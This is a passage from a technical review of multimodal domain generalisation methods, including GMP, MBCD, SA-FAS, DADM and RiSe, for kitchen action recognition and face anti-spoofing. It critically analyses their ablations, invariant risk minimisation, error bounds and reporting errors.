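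The video branch shows the same pattern. Joint training lowers its score by 4.27 points in the source domain and 6.12 in the target. OGM-GE and Gradient-Blending recover about half of the source drop but less than a fifth of the target drop, while GMP recovers more than half of both. This suggests that undertraining is not the whole problem, because if it were, ordinary balancing should help as much in a new kitchen.

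By contrast, Yarici and AlRegib's video encoder lost slightly less in the target domain than in the source domain, which supports undertraining as the explanation. The two papers might disagree because they used different testing methods. Li and colleagues do not say whether they gave each branch a new classifier or used its part of the joint one.

GMP's advantage might also come more from removing domain information than from balancing. Li and colleagues present the two-part loss as their general set-up, so the ordinary joint model presumably uses it too, but they don't confirm this. If the joint model lacks the domain objective, some of GMP's gain comes from adding it. They also don't report results for a video-only model with the domain objective, which would be a useful control.

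In their ablations, each part has a small effect on its own. On EPIC-Kitchens, scaling the gradients adds 0.92 points and projection adds 0.28, while using both adds 2.30. On HAC, they add 1.19 and 1.55 separately and 3.05 together. Differences of a few tenths mean little without a measure of spread.

### Averaged weights and the modality that converges first

Modality-Balanced Collaborative Distillation (MBCD), by Wang and colleagues, starts from a technique that works well for unimodal models. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network whose weights $\bar\Theta$ are a running average of the weights $\Theta$ during training:

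$$\bar\Theta_t = \beta\,\bar\Theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\Theta_t .$$

The average tends to lie in a flat region, where small changes in the weights barely raise the loss, and models in such regions are often more accurate in new domains.

Wang and colleagues argue that averaging favours the modality that converges first. The averaged weights lag behind the current ones, and with their choice of $\beta = 0.999$ the average covers roughly the last thousand steps. If a weight jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, its average reaches 0.63 after 1,000 steps and 0.98 after 4,000. Early in training, the averaged network can therefore combine a well-trained encoder for the fast modality with a half-trained encoder for the slow one. Too much averaging certainly reduces accuracy, which falls from 67.58% to 58.72% on EPIC-Kitchens when they use $\beta = 0.9999$. Given their batch size and number of clips,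 the starting weights would still make up about half of that average at the end of training.

But the averaged copy does not feed back into ordinary training, so averaging alone cannot make a slow encoder learn more slowly. It can only preserve an imbalance that training has already produced. The lag matters more in MBCD because the averaged copy also serves as a teacher.

MBCD first limits the fast modality by dropout. It measures each modality's confidence as the average of the highest probability in its predictions, whether or not those predictions are correct. If $r$ is the ratio of one modality's confidence to that of the others, MBCD drops that modality from fusion during training with probability $\tanh(\max(r-1,0))$. For example, if video has a confidence of 0.9 and audio has 0.6, then $r = 1.5$ for video, and MBCD drops it 46% of the time.

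The teacher then helps train the slow modality. Its fused prediction is the training target for the student's fused prediction and for a separate classifier on each encoder, so the audio encoder learns from a prediction that already uses the video. The method also takes a trial gradient step on each encoder's own loss before computing the fused loss, which favours updates that reduce both losses.

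Wang and colleagues report means and standard deviations over three seeds. These are the results for unseen kitchens:

| Inputs and training | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | Kitchen 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, audio: ordinary | 52.04 ± 0.60 | 60.73 ± 1.69 | 57.92 ± 1.40 | 56.90 |
| Video, audio: MBCD | 58.06 ± 0.50 | 68.10 ± 0.35 | 63.31 ± 0.21 | 63.16 |
| Video, audio, flow: ordinary | 49.46 ± 0.83 | 53.70 ± 1.78 | 48.50 ± 3.91 | 50.55 |
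| Video, audio, flow: MBCD | 63.63 ± 0.39 | 73.18 ± 0.59 | 65.92 ± 0.44 | 67.58 |

These gains far exceed the variation between seeds. However, the 17-point gain with three inputs is misleading because the baseline is unusually poor. The baseline scores lower with all three inputs than with any two, and adding audio to video and flow lowers its score by almost ten points. Yarici and AlRegib got 61.47% from ordinary training on the same three inputs, and Dong and colleagues got 63.02%, so the drop is probably specific to Wang and colleagues' training set-up. MBCD would lead those baselines by about five or six points.

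On HAC, MBCD reaches 71.62% with all three inputs. With only video and audio, it reaches 70.66%, below the 71.25% of Fan and colleagues' method. Most of that deficit comes from cartoons, where MBCD scores 53.09 ± 1.84 and the older method scores 55.48 ± 1.41. A gap of this size could be due to the choice of random seeds.

In the ablation on kitchen sound and optical flow, averaging alone raises accuracy from 56.47% to 60.94%. This is about two-thirds of the full method's gain, even though averaging is the step that supposedly favours the fast modality. Adding adaptive dropout to averaging gains another 0.65 points, and the full method reaches 63.08%.

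Another comparison, on HAC with sound and flow, tests whether dropout has to target the dominant modality. MBCD scores 57.43% without dropout, 58.88% when it drops modalities with a fixed probability of one-half, and 59.48% with adaptive dropout. The 0.6-point difference between fixed and adaptive dropout is close to the variation between seeds, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on detecting which modality is ahead.

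### Inferring the cause from the remedy

Random modality dropout could also help without reducing competition. A cue that requires both modalities, such as the two bits whose exclusive-or predicts the label, disappears whenever one input is missing. Dropout makes such cues less useful during training, so it encourages each encoder to learn cues that work alone. A gain from dropout could therefore come from reducing modality competition, reliance on spurious cross-modal correlations, or both.

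Ordinary balancing might even strengthen a spurious joint cue. A badly trained audio encoder may not detect the audio half of the cue, and training it better could give the classifier both halves. Source accuracy would then rise more than target accuracy, as it did with OGM-GE and Gradient-Blending. The same result would follow from Li and colleagues' explanation, that these methods don't account for how well each modality transfers.

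Encoders can also recover without balancing. Yarici and AlRegib restored most of what their encoders had lost by penalising low feature diversity, without comparing one modality with another. Both their penalty and GMP help specialised methods less than standard fusion. The penalty adds about five points to standard fusion models and about two to specialised ones, while GMP adds 2.30 points to plain fusion in the kitchens and between 0.61 and 1.70 to four specialised methods. The two remedies may therefore partly correct the same weakness in different ways.

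Applying each remedy to a unimodal model, as Yarici and AlRegib did with theirs, would help separate the explanations. Weight averaging can also improve a video-only model, so only the part of its multimodal gain that exceeds the unimodal gain relates to fusion.

Testing whether sensor unreliability causes the failures requires an experiment that changes only the sensor. Researchers could film the same live and fake faces with two depth cameras at once, then train a network on images from one camera and test it on images from the other, keeping the colour images, attacks and lighting the same. If unreliable depth is the cause, the fused network should be less accurate than a colour-only one after the switch, and muting should remove most of the difference. The uncertainty estimates should also rise where the two cameras' depth images differ most. If they stayed low there while accuracy fell,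 the new camera would be producing stable but misleading features, which this kind of muting cannot detect.

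## Training one decision rule for all domains: invariant risk minimisation with several modalities

Rebalancing the modalities or muting a sensor changes what the encoders learn, but the classifier on top can still use any cue that works on average over the source datasets. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) restricts the classifier too, by requiring the same classifier to be the best available in every source domain. Several face anti-spoofing methods use IRM, including SA-FAS for colour images alone, and DADM and RiSe for colour, depth and infrared images. All three had low error rates on unseen datasets in their developers' tests. But IRM itself seems to account for only a small part of this performance, and each extra modality can raise the number of source domains that IRM needs.

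### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss in each source domain. They take the gradient with respect to a dummy multiplier, while other versions take it with respect to all the classifier's weights.

Another kind of penalty compares the domains with each other. If $g^e$ is the average gradient in domain $e$, it adds

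$$\sum_{e < e'} \big\| g^{e} - g^{e'} \big\|^2 .$$

Suppose the classifier has a single weight, and the gradient for this weight is 0.3 in one domain and −0.3 in the other. Ordinary training on the merged data stops there because the average gradient is zero, although the first domain would do better with a smaller weight and the second with a larger one. The squared gradients add up to 0.18, and the penalty that compares the domains is 0.36, so either penalty still pushes the encoder towards features for which the same weight works best in both domains.

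### SA-FAS: keep the domain, align the classifier

*Rethinking Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied IRM to colour images with a method called SA-FAS. Most earlier methods tried to remove all information about the source dataset from the features, often with an adversary like the domain discriminator in GMP. Sun and colleagues argue that this removal may not carry over to an unseen dataset. They also warn that when features from blurry and sharp datasets are mixed together, the classifier may use sharpness to separate the live faces of one dataset from the fakes of the other.

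SA-FAS therefore keeps the domain information. A contrastive loss pulls together the features of images that share both a dataset and a label, and pushes all others apart, so three source datasets give six clusters. The alignment step is then meant to make one flat boundary separate live from fake in all three datasets.

For this step, Sun and colleagues replace the gradient penalty with a method that they call PG-IRM. Each domain has its own classifier $w_e$. In every training step, $w_e$ first moves down the gradient of the loss to a new position $\tilde w_e$, and then a little way towards the classifier $w_{\text{far}}$ of another domain, whichever is farthest away:

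$$w_e \leftarrow \alpha\, \tilde w_e + (1-\alpha)\, w_{\text{far}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.995 .$$

The pull starts after 20 epochs (passes through the training data). At test time, SA-FAS uses the average of the classifiers.

The comparison of the options used four colour datasets with printed and replayed attacks, three for training and the fourth for testing. The ± figures presumably show variation over the last ten epochs rather than between separate runs.

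| Training | HTER | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 17.22 ± 1.26 | 90.21 ± 1.38 |
| Adversary that removes domain information | 17.93 ± 1.02 | 90.66 ± 0.56 |
| IRM with a gradient penalty | 17.41 ± 0.77 | 91.16 ± 0.52 |
| Contrastive loss alone | 17.03 ± 1.73 | 90.68 ± 1.29 |
| PG-IRM alone | 15.58 ± 0.96 | 92.03 ± 0.62 |
| SA-FAS (contrastive loss and PG-IRM) | 14.25 ± 0.79 | 92.93 ± 0.49 |

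The gradient penalty did not lower the HTER, while PG-IRM lowered it by 1.64 points, though perhaps not by enforcing the IRM constraint. Sun and colleagues prove that IRM is equivalent to a problem with several classifiers that must coincide and each be optimal in their own domain, but the averaging step only makes them coincide.

A small calculation shows the difference. Keep the features fixed, and let the loss in domain $e$ be $\tfrac12 (w - b_e)^2$, so that $b_e$ is the best weight there. With two domains and learning rate $\eta$, the updates settle where

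$$\frac{w_1 + w_2}{2} = \frac{b_1 + b_2}{2}, \qquad w_1 - w_2 = \frac{\alpha\eta}{2(1-\alpha) + \alpha\eta}\,(b_1 - b_2).$$

The average classifier is the same one that ordinary training would find. At Sun and colleagues' initial learning rate of 0.005, the two classifiers end up a third as far apart as the best ones, and at the final rate of 0.00125, about a ninth. They move closer even though the best ones are as far apart as before. Sun and colleagues confirm that the angle between the classifiers shrinks to almost nothing during training, but this would also happen with features that are not invariant. The encoder can learn features for which the same classifier is best in both domains, since that lowers the loss, but ordinary training with one shared classifier favours such features for the same reason.

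Their measurements on the unseen datasets are better evidence. They compared the direction from the centre of the live faces to the centre of the fakes with the direction in which the classifier separates them. PG-IRM brought the two directions closer together, and snapshots of the network in which they were closer had a higher AUC.

Sun and colleagues also point out that papers commonly report results from the epoch with the lowest error on the test dataset, which a developer without test data could not identify. SA-FAS has an average HTER of 7.8% when the epoch is chosen this way, but about 14% when results are averaged over the last ten epochs. For the older method SSDG, the figure rises from 11.3% to 20.5%.

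### What an adversary over several modalities would have to see

In the table, the adversary did no better than ordinary training. With several modalities, researchers can use an adversary for each modality, which removes traces of the domain from that modality's encoder, or a joint adversary that receives the fused features.

Suppose that the exclusive-or of the two camera bits predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in one source domain and 80% in another. Neither separate adversaries nor a joint one can use these bits to tell the domains apart, because all four combinations are equally common in both, so the bits are not removed. Only an adversary that receives both the fused features and the label could distinguish the domains, and it would be right just 57.5% of the time. That signal may be too weak to change the encoders much.

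### DADM: aligning modalities as well as domains

*DADM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average HTER of 28.77% on the four multimodal datasets for SA-FAS with three inputs stacked as channels. DADM combines the PG-IRM classifier from SA-FAS with a transformer that has a branch for each modality, and its average HTER is 13.63%. Lin and colleagues' later comparison gives 31.17% for SA-FAS, but that row repeats another method's results, shifted by one target dataset.

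DADM addresses two kinds of misalignment. The first occurs within a domain, where the usefulness of a modality depends on the attack. Depth reveals a printed photograph but may not reveal a rigid mask. DADM therefore combines the modalities in pairs after the attention step in each transformer layer. For each pair, a small convolutional block computes one mask per modality, with a value between 0 and 1 for every image patch. Each modality's features are multiplied by its mask, so a patch with a value of 0.1 contributes little to later computation.

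To train the masks, Yang and colleagues try to maximise the mutual information between the two modalities. They summarise each modality's masked features by an average, $a$ for one and $b$ for the other, and use a standard lower bound. For any score function $f$,

$$I(a; b) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}\big[f(a,b)\big] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[e^{f(a,b)}\big].$$

A good score function gives true pairs high scores and shuffled pairs low ones. Usually a separate network learns this function, but Yang and colleagues avoid training one by setting $f(a,b) = (a+b)/2$.

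This choice defeats the purpose, because the average of $a+b$ is the same for true pairs and shuffled pairs. The bound can then never exceed zero, however closely the modalities are related. If $a$ and $b$ are normally distributed with variances $s_a^2$ and $s_b^2$, it equals

$$-\frac{s_a^2 + s_b^2}{8},$$

and the correlation between them doesn't appear. As written, the term only trains the summaries to vary less from face to face.

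The term still lowered the HTER from 14.31% to 13.63%, perhaps as a mild regulariser. Yang and colleagues also tried two proper estimators of mutual information in its place, which gave 14.40% and 15.80%, no better than leaving the term out. That is mild evidence against the idea that the modalities should share more information. RiSe, which has an author in common with Yang and colleagues' paper, tries to make them share less. It does this by reducing its Risk 2, which measures the same gap between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals that mutual information does.

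The DADM paper's formula for gradient balancing contains another error, probably a misprint. DADM uses ReGrad, which comes from MMDG and keeps only the helpful part of the faster modality's gradient. The paper swaps the formula's two cases, so when the gradients conflict, the update keeps the part that opposes the other modality.

### Hyperplanes and angles

The other misalignment in DADM is between domains. PG-IRM aligns the domains' hyperplanes (the flat boundaries of their classifiers), and a further loss aligns angles. If $z_i^{e}$ is the feature vector of modality $i$ for a face from domain $e$, the loss on faces from two domains $e$ and $e'$ has three parts:

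$$\underbrace{\big(\cos(z_i^{e}, z_i^{e'}) - 1\big)^2}_{\text{live faces}}, \qquad \underbrace{\big(\cos(z_i^{e}, z_i^{e'}) - 0.85\big)^2}_{\text{fakes}}, \qquad \underbrace{\big(\cos(z_i^{e}, z_j^{e}) - \cos(z_i^{e'}, z_j^{e'})\big)^2}_{\text{two modalities } i \text{ and } j} .$$

The features of live faces should point in the same direction in every domain, and those of fakes in roughly the same direction. The last term of the loss compares faces with the same label across domains and penalises the squared difference in the cosine similarity between their colour and depth features. If these features are 60° apart for live faces in one dataset and 90° apart in another, the term adds $(0.5 - 0)^2 = 0.25$.

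This last part matches the definition of a spurious cross-modal correlation more closely than Risk 2 does, because it accounts for the label and compares the relation between modalities across domains. But it measures only an angle. It also compares individual faces, so it penalises ordinary variation that is the same in every dataset.

Yang and colleagues justify the angle loss with a calculation. If the angle between a modality's features in two domains is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average cosine is $e^{-\sigma^2/2}\cos\mu$. With $\mu = 0$, a standard deviation of 29° gives 0.88 and one of 57° gives 0.61, so the fused features of the two domains become less correlated as the angles vary more. They also apply the formula within one domain, but it doesn't work there because the angle is between a vector and itself, which is always zero.

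The ablations show how much each part contributes to the average HTER:

| Network | Training objective | HTER |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | ordinary | 31.14% |
| With masks and adapters | MMDG's clustering loss | 21.75% |
| The same, with gradient balancing | clustering loss, information term | 17.17% |
| The same | PG-IRM | 16.54% |
| The same | PG-IRM, angle loss | 14.31% |
| The same (full DADM) | PG-IRM, angle loss, information term | 13.63% |

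Most of the improvement came before IRM was added. Switching to PG-IRM gained 0.63 points, though the same step also removed the information term. If that term contributed 0.68 points there, as it did at the end, PG-IRM itself gained about 1.3. Switching the adapters to a convolution that also uses the differences between neighbouring patches gained 1.08 points. The angle loss gained 2.23 points, but Yang and colleagues did not test it without PG-IRM.

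These figures are probably too optimistic. In the published algorithm, DADM tests the network on the target dataset after each round of training and keeps the version that does best, the practice Sun and colleagues criticised. The loss weights and the value of 0.85 also look tuned to target error, since Yang and colleagues chose each setting for the lowest HTER on the unseen datasets.

### Asymmetric IRM: a sphere with one learned radius

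SA-FAS and DADM both separate live faces from fakes with a flat boundary. Lin and colleagues use a sphere instead in RiSe, the method that accompanies their error bounds, because they assume that live faces cluster tightly and fakes are scattered. They call this part of the method Asymmetric IRM.

Each encoder's features pass through a small two-layer network, the projector, which outputs a vector $z$. The classifier uses only the length of $z$, and its only trainable parameter is a radius $r$:

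$$\text{live score} = r - \|z\|, \qquad \text{fake score} = \|z\| - r .$$

Features inside the sphere count as live and features outside as fake. The usual softmax turns the two scores into a probability of being fake,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(\|z\| - r)}} .$$

When $r = 1$, a face whose feature vector has length 0.6 lies inside the sphere and gets $p = 0.31$, while a face whose vector has length 1.8 lies outside and gets $p = 0.83$. The vectors (0.6, 0) and (0, −0.6) get the same prediction because they have the same length and direction has no effect.

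Only live scores are also limited, since a live face can get no closer to the centre than zero while a fake can lie arbitrarily far away. Lin and colleagues start training with $r = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, at which the model gives even a vector of length zero only an 80% probability of being live. The classifier has no other parameter, and starting $r$ at 0.13 or 3.05 instead raised the average HTER from 7.70% to over 10%.

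Since direction is unconstrained, Lin and colleagues use it to encode the domain. Their angular loss pulls together the directions of faces from the same dataset, whether live or fake, and pushes apart those of faces from different datasets. DADM's angle loss does nearly the opposite, at least for live faces, because it is designed to align their directions across datasets.

Asymmetric IRM also adds the second kind of gradient penalty, which compares the domains. Here $g^e$ is the average gradient with respect to the features. RiSe has one sphere and one penalty for each modality, and another sphere and penalty for the fused features, which it uses to make the final decision.

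The gradient for a single face has a simple form. With $y = 1$ for a fake and $y = 0$ for a live face, it is

$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = 2\,(p - y)\,\frac{z}{\|z\|},$$

a vector along the same line as $z$ itself. For the live face of length 0.6, the gradient points outwards with length 0.62, so a training step shortens the vector. For the fake of length 1.8 the gradient points inwards, and training lengthens the vector.

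Now suppose that the angular loss succeeds completely and all the faces of a dataset point in one direction $u_e$. The average gradient is then

$$g^e = 2\,(\bar p_e - \bar y_e)\,u_e ,$$

where $\bar p_e$ is the average predicted probability of a fake in that dataset and $\bar y_e$ the true share of fakes. If the directions differ between datasets, the penalty is zero only when the two averages are equal in each of them. This is also the condition for $r$ to be the best radius in each dataset, so in this case the penalty does enforce IRM for the radius.

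But this requirement is weak enough that features encoding only a spurious cue can meet it. Suppose live and fake faces are equally common, and the features have length 0.5 when the cue indicates "live" and 1.5 when it indicates "fake". The cue is right 80% of the time in one source dataset and 90% in the other. With $r = 1$, $p$ is 0.27 for half of the faces in each dataset and 0.73 for the other half, so its average is 0.5 in both, which is the true share of fakes. No other radius would do better in either dataset, and the penalty is zero.

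The cue is like the green background behind the cows, which IRM with a more flexible classifier rejects because its reliability varies. A radius can only correct the balance between the two classes, so it cannot adjust how much the classifier relies on the cue.

### How much complexity is left

Lin and colleagues prove that the complexity term in their PAC-Bayes bound falls from $O(d) + O(K)$ for a hyperplane, with $d$ features and $K$ attack types, to $O(1)$ for the sphere. This is right for the radius alone, since the term then depends on neither the number of features nor the number of attack types. The term grows with the logarithm of the number of training examples, but this hardly matters because the bound divides the term by that number.

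With the 30,000 examples from the earlier illustration and some convenient assumptions about the prior, the term is about 3.5. It loosens the error bound by less than one percentage point, compared with 11 percentage points for a hyperplane in 768 dimensions.

However, the projector is also trained on the same faces. It maps 768 features to 192 and back to 768, which takes about 295,000 weights for each modality. If we counted these weights the way the illustration counted those of the hyperplane, the square root would be 2.2, and the bound would be useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The adapters in the encoder would add more weights.

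A trainable projector can also reproduce a flat boundary. Suppose a hyperplane classifies a face with features $x$ as fake when $w \cdot x > 0$. If the projector's output has length $e^{w \cdot x}$, classifying faces as fake when they fall outside a radius of 1 gives the same results, and a two-layer network can approximate such a projector. The hyperplane's complexity is then in the projector, which the bound doesn't cover.

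The $O(1)$ result would hold if the features came from other data and stayed fixed. A comparison of the two complete systems would have to include the projector and adapters in both, and replacing 768 weights with one radius would then make little difference. RiSe also trains a linear classifier on the features before the projector, as an auxiliary task to stabilise early training.

### Where a sphere fits and where it doesn't

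A sphere suits tasks with one compact class and an open-ended set of exceptions, such as new kinds of attack. When Lin and colleagues put the fakes in the centre instead, the average HTER rose to 12.93%, higher than without IRM.

Anomaly detection, which Lin and colleagues mention as a possible extension, has the same structure if normal operation is uniform. This may not hold for a motor that runs normally at many speeds, because its normal recordings could be as scattered as its faulty ones.

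The eight kitchen actions are a poor match because eight classes would need nested shells, and a clip halfway between "wash" and "pour" would fall in the shell of whatever action lay between them. Positive and negative film reviews are both varied, so neither class belongs in the centre. The same is true of cows and camels, and of any medical task that distinguishes one disease from another.

Even in face anti-spoofing, a classifier based on length has a weakness that SA-FAS avoids. If a new camera with stronger contrast doubled the length of every feature vector, a live face with a vector of length 0.6 would move to 1.2 and fall outside a sphere of radius 1. SA-FAS scales all features to length 1 before classification, so this change would not affect it. Lin and colleagues expect live faces from an unseen dataset to stay within the radius, but training constrains the lengths only for the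 source datasets.

### Too few domains for too many cues

The best-known objections to IRM concern the number of domains it needs and its use with neural networks. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that even with linear features, IRM can fail unless there are more source domains than spurious features.

Suppose that a colour feature $x_1$ and a depth feature $x_2$ are both spurious. Within each class they are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Their averages, positive for fakes and negative for live faces, depend on the domain:

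| Domain | Colour, $x_1$ | Depth, $x_2$ | Sum, $x_1 + x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | ±2 | ±1 | ±3 |
| Source 2 | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 |
| Target | ∓1 | ∓1 | ∓2 |

The best weight for a feature is twice its average divided by its variance. For colour alone, this weight is 4 in the first source domain and 2 in the second, so colour fails IRM's constraint. Depth fails for the same reason. But the best weight for the sum of the two features is 3 in both domains, so the sum satisfies the constraint. It classifies 98% of faces correctly in the source domains but 8% in the target domain, where both cues reverse.

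A third source domain with averages of ±1 and 0 would rule out the sum. In general, each domain after the first adds one equation that a combination of spurious features must satisfy, so ruling out all combinations of $k$ such features takes at least $k + 1$ domains. With one spurious feature per modality, a colour-only model needs two source domains, while a model with colour, depth and infrared needs four, one more than the main face anti-spoofing protocol provides.

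Constraints on separate modalities, like those in RiSe, would help in this example if the classifier were flexible enough, since colour and depth each fail on their own. But as the exclusive-or example showed, these constraints cannot replace the one on the fused features.

The problem is worse with neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a non-linear encoder can satisfy the constraint almost perfectly on the source data and still use spurious features wherever the target data differ enough from the source. Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the practical form of IRM, which restricts the classifier, can accept features that the full constraint would reject. Asymmetric IRM restricts the classifier further by using a single radius.

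In principle, these objections also apply to DADM and RiSe. Both use non-linear encoders with 768 features per modality and have two or three source datasets. Cameras, lighting, resolution and the mix of attacks could easily introduce more than two spurious features. Splitting each dataset by camera or lighting would provide more domains, but would help only if the spurious correlations differed between the parts.

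The low error rates therefore probably have other causes. The ablations also suggest this, since ordinary IRM improved RiSe's average HTER by only 0.74 points, close to the gain in DADM. Neither paper reports the effect of adding IRM to a network trained on colour alone, so it is unclear whether IRM helps fused models more than unimodal ones.

Training on two datasets instead of three should hurt a method that depends on IRM. In the two tests of this kind, DADM's average HTER rose by only 2.9 points, to 16.5%, while MMDG's rose by 9.1. But FLIP fine-tunes CLIP with no invariance constraint, and its average HTER rose by only 3.8 points, so a method doesn't need IRM to withstand the loss of a source dataset.

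## Training that separates lasting features from spurious ones

IRM selects features indirectly, through a constraint on the classifier that needs more source domains than most datasets provide. Other methods work on the features directly, splitting or scrambling each modality's features during training to reduce the influence of cues specific to the source domains. These methods raise accuracy on unseen domains, but they differ in what they separate. RiSe is designed to make the modalities independent of one another, while SimMMDG and a later method pull them together. CmIR searches for causal features within each modality.

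### Swapping frequency bands between faces

Lin and colleagues designed RiSe to reduce both risks in their error bound. It addresses Risk 1 with asymmetric IRM, which uses a spherical boundary. An auxiliary task called Multimodal Synergy Disentanglement (MMSD) addresses Risk 2, the dependence between modalities in the source data.

MMSD works on the encoders' features, which form a 14 × 14 grid of patches with 768 numbers per patch. Given, for example, the colour features of one face and the depth features of another, it uses a Fourier transform to split each grid into a low-frequency part, which changes slowly across the face, and a high-frequency part, which changes quickly. It then combines the low-frequency part of the colour features with the high-frequency part of the depth features, and vice versa.

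Lin and colleagues set the cutoff between the bands at a radius of 1. If the mask is centred on the zero frequency, as is usual, only that one frequency falls inside it. The "low" band is then just the average of each feature over the face, and the "high" band is everything else. To see what the swap does, take a single feature on a grid of only four patches:

| Features | Average | Deviations from the average | Patch values |
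|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, face A | 5 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 4, 6, 5, 5 |
| Depth, face B | 2 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
| Colour average, depth deviations | 5 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 6, 6 |
| Depth average, colour deviations | 2 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 3, 2, 2 |

For each position in the grid, MMSD picks one of the four versions at random, so the third patch could be 5, 3, 6 or 2. MMSD then shuffles the patches.

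Small networks, called heads, have to undo the scrambling. For each patch, one head names the modality that supplied the low band and another names the modality that supplied the high band. A further head estimates where the patch was before the shuffle. The loss adds up their errors over the modalities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMSD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} + \sum_{m}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{low}}^{m} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{high}}^{m}\big).$$

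(The published formula for the two band losses has an extra minus sign, presumably a misprint, which would reward wrong answers.) The gradient of this loss also reaches the encoders. Lin and colleagues expect it to teach the encoders features that are recognisable regardless of which other features accompany them, because the patches from face B give no information about face A.

### Which dependence does the task remove?

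Lin and colleagues argue that minimising this loss drives the joint distribution of the features towards the product of the marginals, which would bring Risk 2 to zero. Making the features independent would remove useful links between them along with spurious ones. For example, a real nose produces shading in the colour image and relief at the same place in the depth image. A bent photograph also has some relief, but it doesn't match the shading. Checking for this match should work with any camera, but a network can't do it if its colour and depth features are independent.

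However, the task doesn't force the features to become independent. An encoder can solve it by marking its features:

- The colour encoder sets one feature to 1 in every patch, and the depth encoder sets the same feature to 0. This gives away the source of the low band.
- Another feature alternates like a chessboard between +1 and −1 for colour, and between +2 and −2 for depth. Its average is zero for both, so its size gives away the source of the high band.
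- Two more features record the patch's row and column, counted from the middle of the grid.

These four features are enough for the heads to make almost no errors. The other 764 features can depend on each other in any way and could even include the two camera bits whose exclusive-or predicted the label, in which case Risk 2 is unchanged.

The proof incorrectly equates being recognisable without the other modality with being independent of it. For example, if two encoders each detect every fake, their features are easy to recognise but strongly dependent on each other.

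The scrambled patches also go only to the heads. The classifier that separates live from fake faces still trains on true pairs of colour and depth, so it can learn a joint cue if the encoders provide the parts of that cue. Re-pairing the classifier's own inputs, as in the experiment proposed earlier for kitchen clips, would act on such cues more directly. MMSD could not do this in its current form, because it mixes live faces with fakes and the mixtures have no clear label.

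Nothing here shows that real encoders learn such markers. Lin and colleagues could have checked this by estimating the dependence between modalities with and without MMSD, but they report only error rates.

### RiSe's results

The error rates are the lowest of the fourteen methods in their comparison. These are HTERs for RiSe and the two strongest multimodal competitors:

| Condition | DADM | MMDG++ | RiSe |
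|---|---|---|---|
| All three inputs | 13.63% | 9.98% | 7.70% |
| Depth missing at test time | 21.56% | 15.11% | 13.52% |
| Infrared missing at test time | 20.82% | 15.56% | 11.53% |
| Colour only at test time | 22.61% | 17.64% | 15.52% |
| Depth and infrared each missing from 70% of training examples | 18.54% | 15.10% | 12.10% |
| Training on C and W, testing on P and S | 12.61% | 10.67% | 8.05% |
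| Training on P and S, testing on C and W | 20.40% | 21.55% | 19.46% |

With all three inputs, RiSe's lead varies a lot by target. On WMCA, RiSe has an HTER of 0.89%, compared with 2.08% for MMDG++ and 11.71% for DADM. On CASIA-CeFA, DADM is slightly better than RiSe, with 16.87% compared with 16.93%.

RiSe's average AUC of 96.69% is 3.7 points above DADM's and 1.5 above MMDG++'s. Its HTER is 44% lower than DADM's but only 23% lower than MMDG++'s. Lin and colleagues describe larger gains, writing that RiSe nearly halves the error of the advanced multimodal methods and raises their AUC by about 6 points. They put the HTERs of DADM and MMDG++ at around 13–15%, but their table lists 9.98% for MMDG++.

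The miscopied SA-FAS row in the main table repeats the results of IADG, another method for colour images, shifted by one column:

| Method | W | S | P | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IADG | 27.02% | 23.04% | 32.06% | 39.24% | 30.34% |
| SA-FAS | 23.04% | 32.06% | 39.24% | 30.34% | 31.17% |

The average for IADG even reappears as the CASIA-CeFA result for SA-FAS. The error doesn't affect RiSe's rank, since SA-FAS is also far behind in the DADM paper's comparison. But the table has no usable result for SA-FAS, the method that introduced IRM to face anti-spoofing.

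FLIP's published average HTER with missing sensors contains a smaller error. It should be 24.93%, not 27.93%, so FLIP is about level with MMDG.

Lin and colleagues suggest that MMSD makes each modality usable without the others. If so, RiSe, which uses MMSD, should lose less than other methods when only colour is available. In the tests with missing sensors, its HTER rises by 7.82 points in that case, compared with 7.66 for MMDG++ and 8.98 for DADM. It loses less than MMDG++ when only infrared is missing, but more when only depth is missing. RiSe therefore seems better in general, rather than less dependent on having all its sensors. A version of RiSe without MMSD would have made a better comparison, but Lin and colleagues tested such versions only with all the inputs present.

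They also didn't train RiSe on colour images alone, so we can't tell from the 15.52% error how much the extra sensors improve on a colour-only system.

### What each part of RiSe contributes

The ablations give these average HTERs with all three inputs:

| Version | HTER |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.11% |
| Asymmetric IRM only | 11.38% |
| MMSD only | 10.21% |
| Asymmetric IRM, shuffling without mixing | 10.04% |
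| Asymmetric IRM, bands mixed but no shuffling | 8.28% |
| Asymmetric IRM, full MMSD except that heads name only the low band | 8.74% |
| Asymmetric IRM, full MMSD except that heads name only the high band | 8.47% |
| Full RiSe | 7.70% |

The baseline is presumably FLIP, since their HTER and AUC match to two decimal places. FLIP learns by matching faces with text, while RiSe uses only CLIP's image encoder, so the first step after the baseline in the table may change more than the component listed.

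Asymmetric IRM alone lowers the HTER by 4.73 points, and MMSD alone lowers it by 5.90. Together they lower it by 8.41, which is less than the sum of the separate gains and so the opposite of the powerful synergy that Lin and colleagues describe. The two modules probably correct some of the same errors, although one is meant for Risk 1 and the other for Risk 2.

Shuffling alone accounts for 1.34 of the 3.68 points that MMSD adds to Asymmetric IRM. Restoring a patch's position doesn't require mixing modalities, so about a third of the gain can be achieved without breaking any link between them. The position task may help simply because it makes the encoders keep local detail that isn't needed to predict the source labels. The penalty on low feature diversity in MER-DG had a similar purpose.

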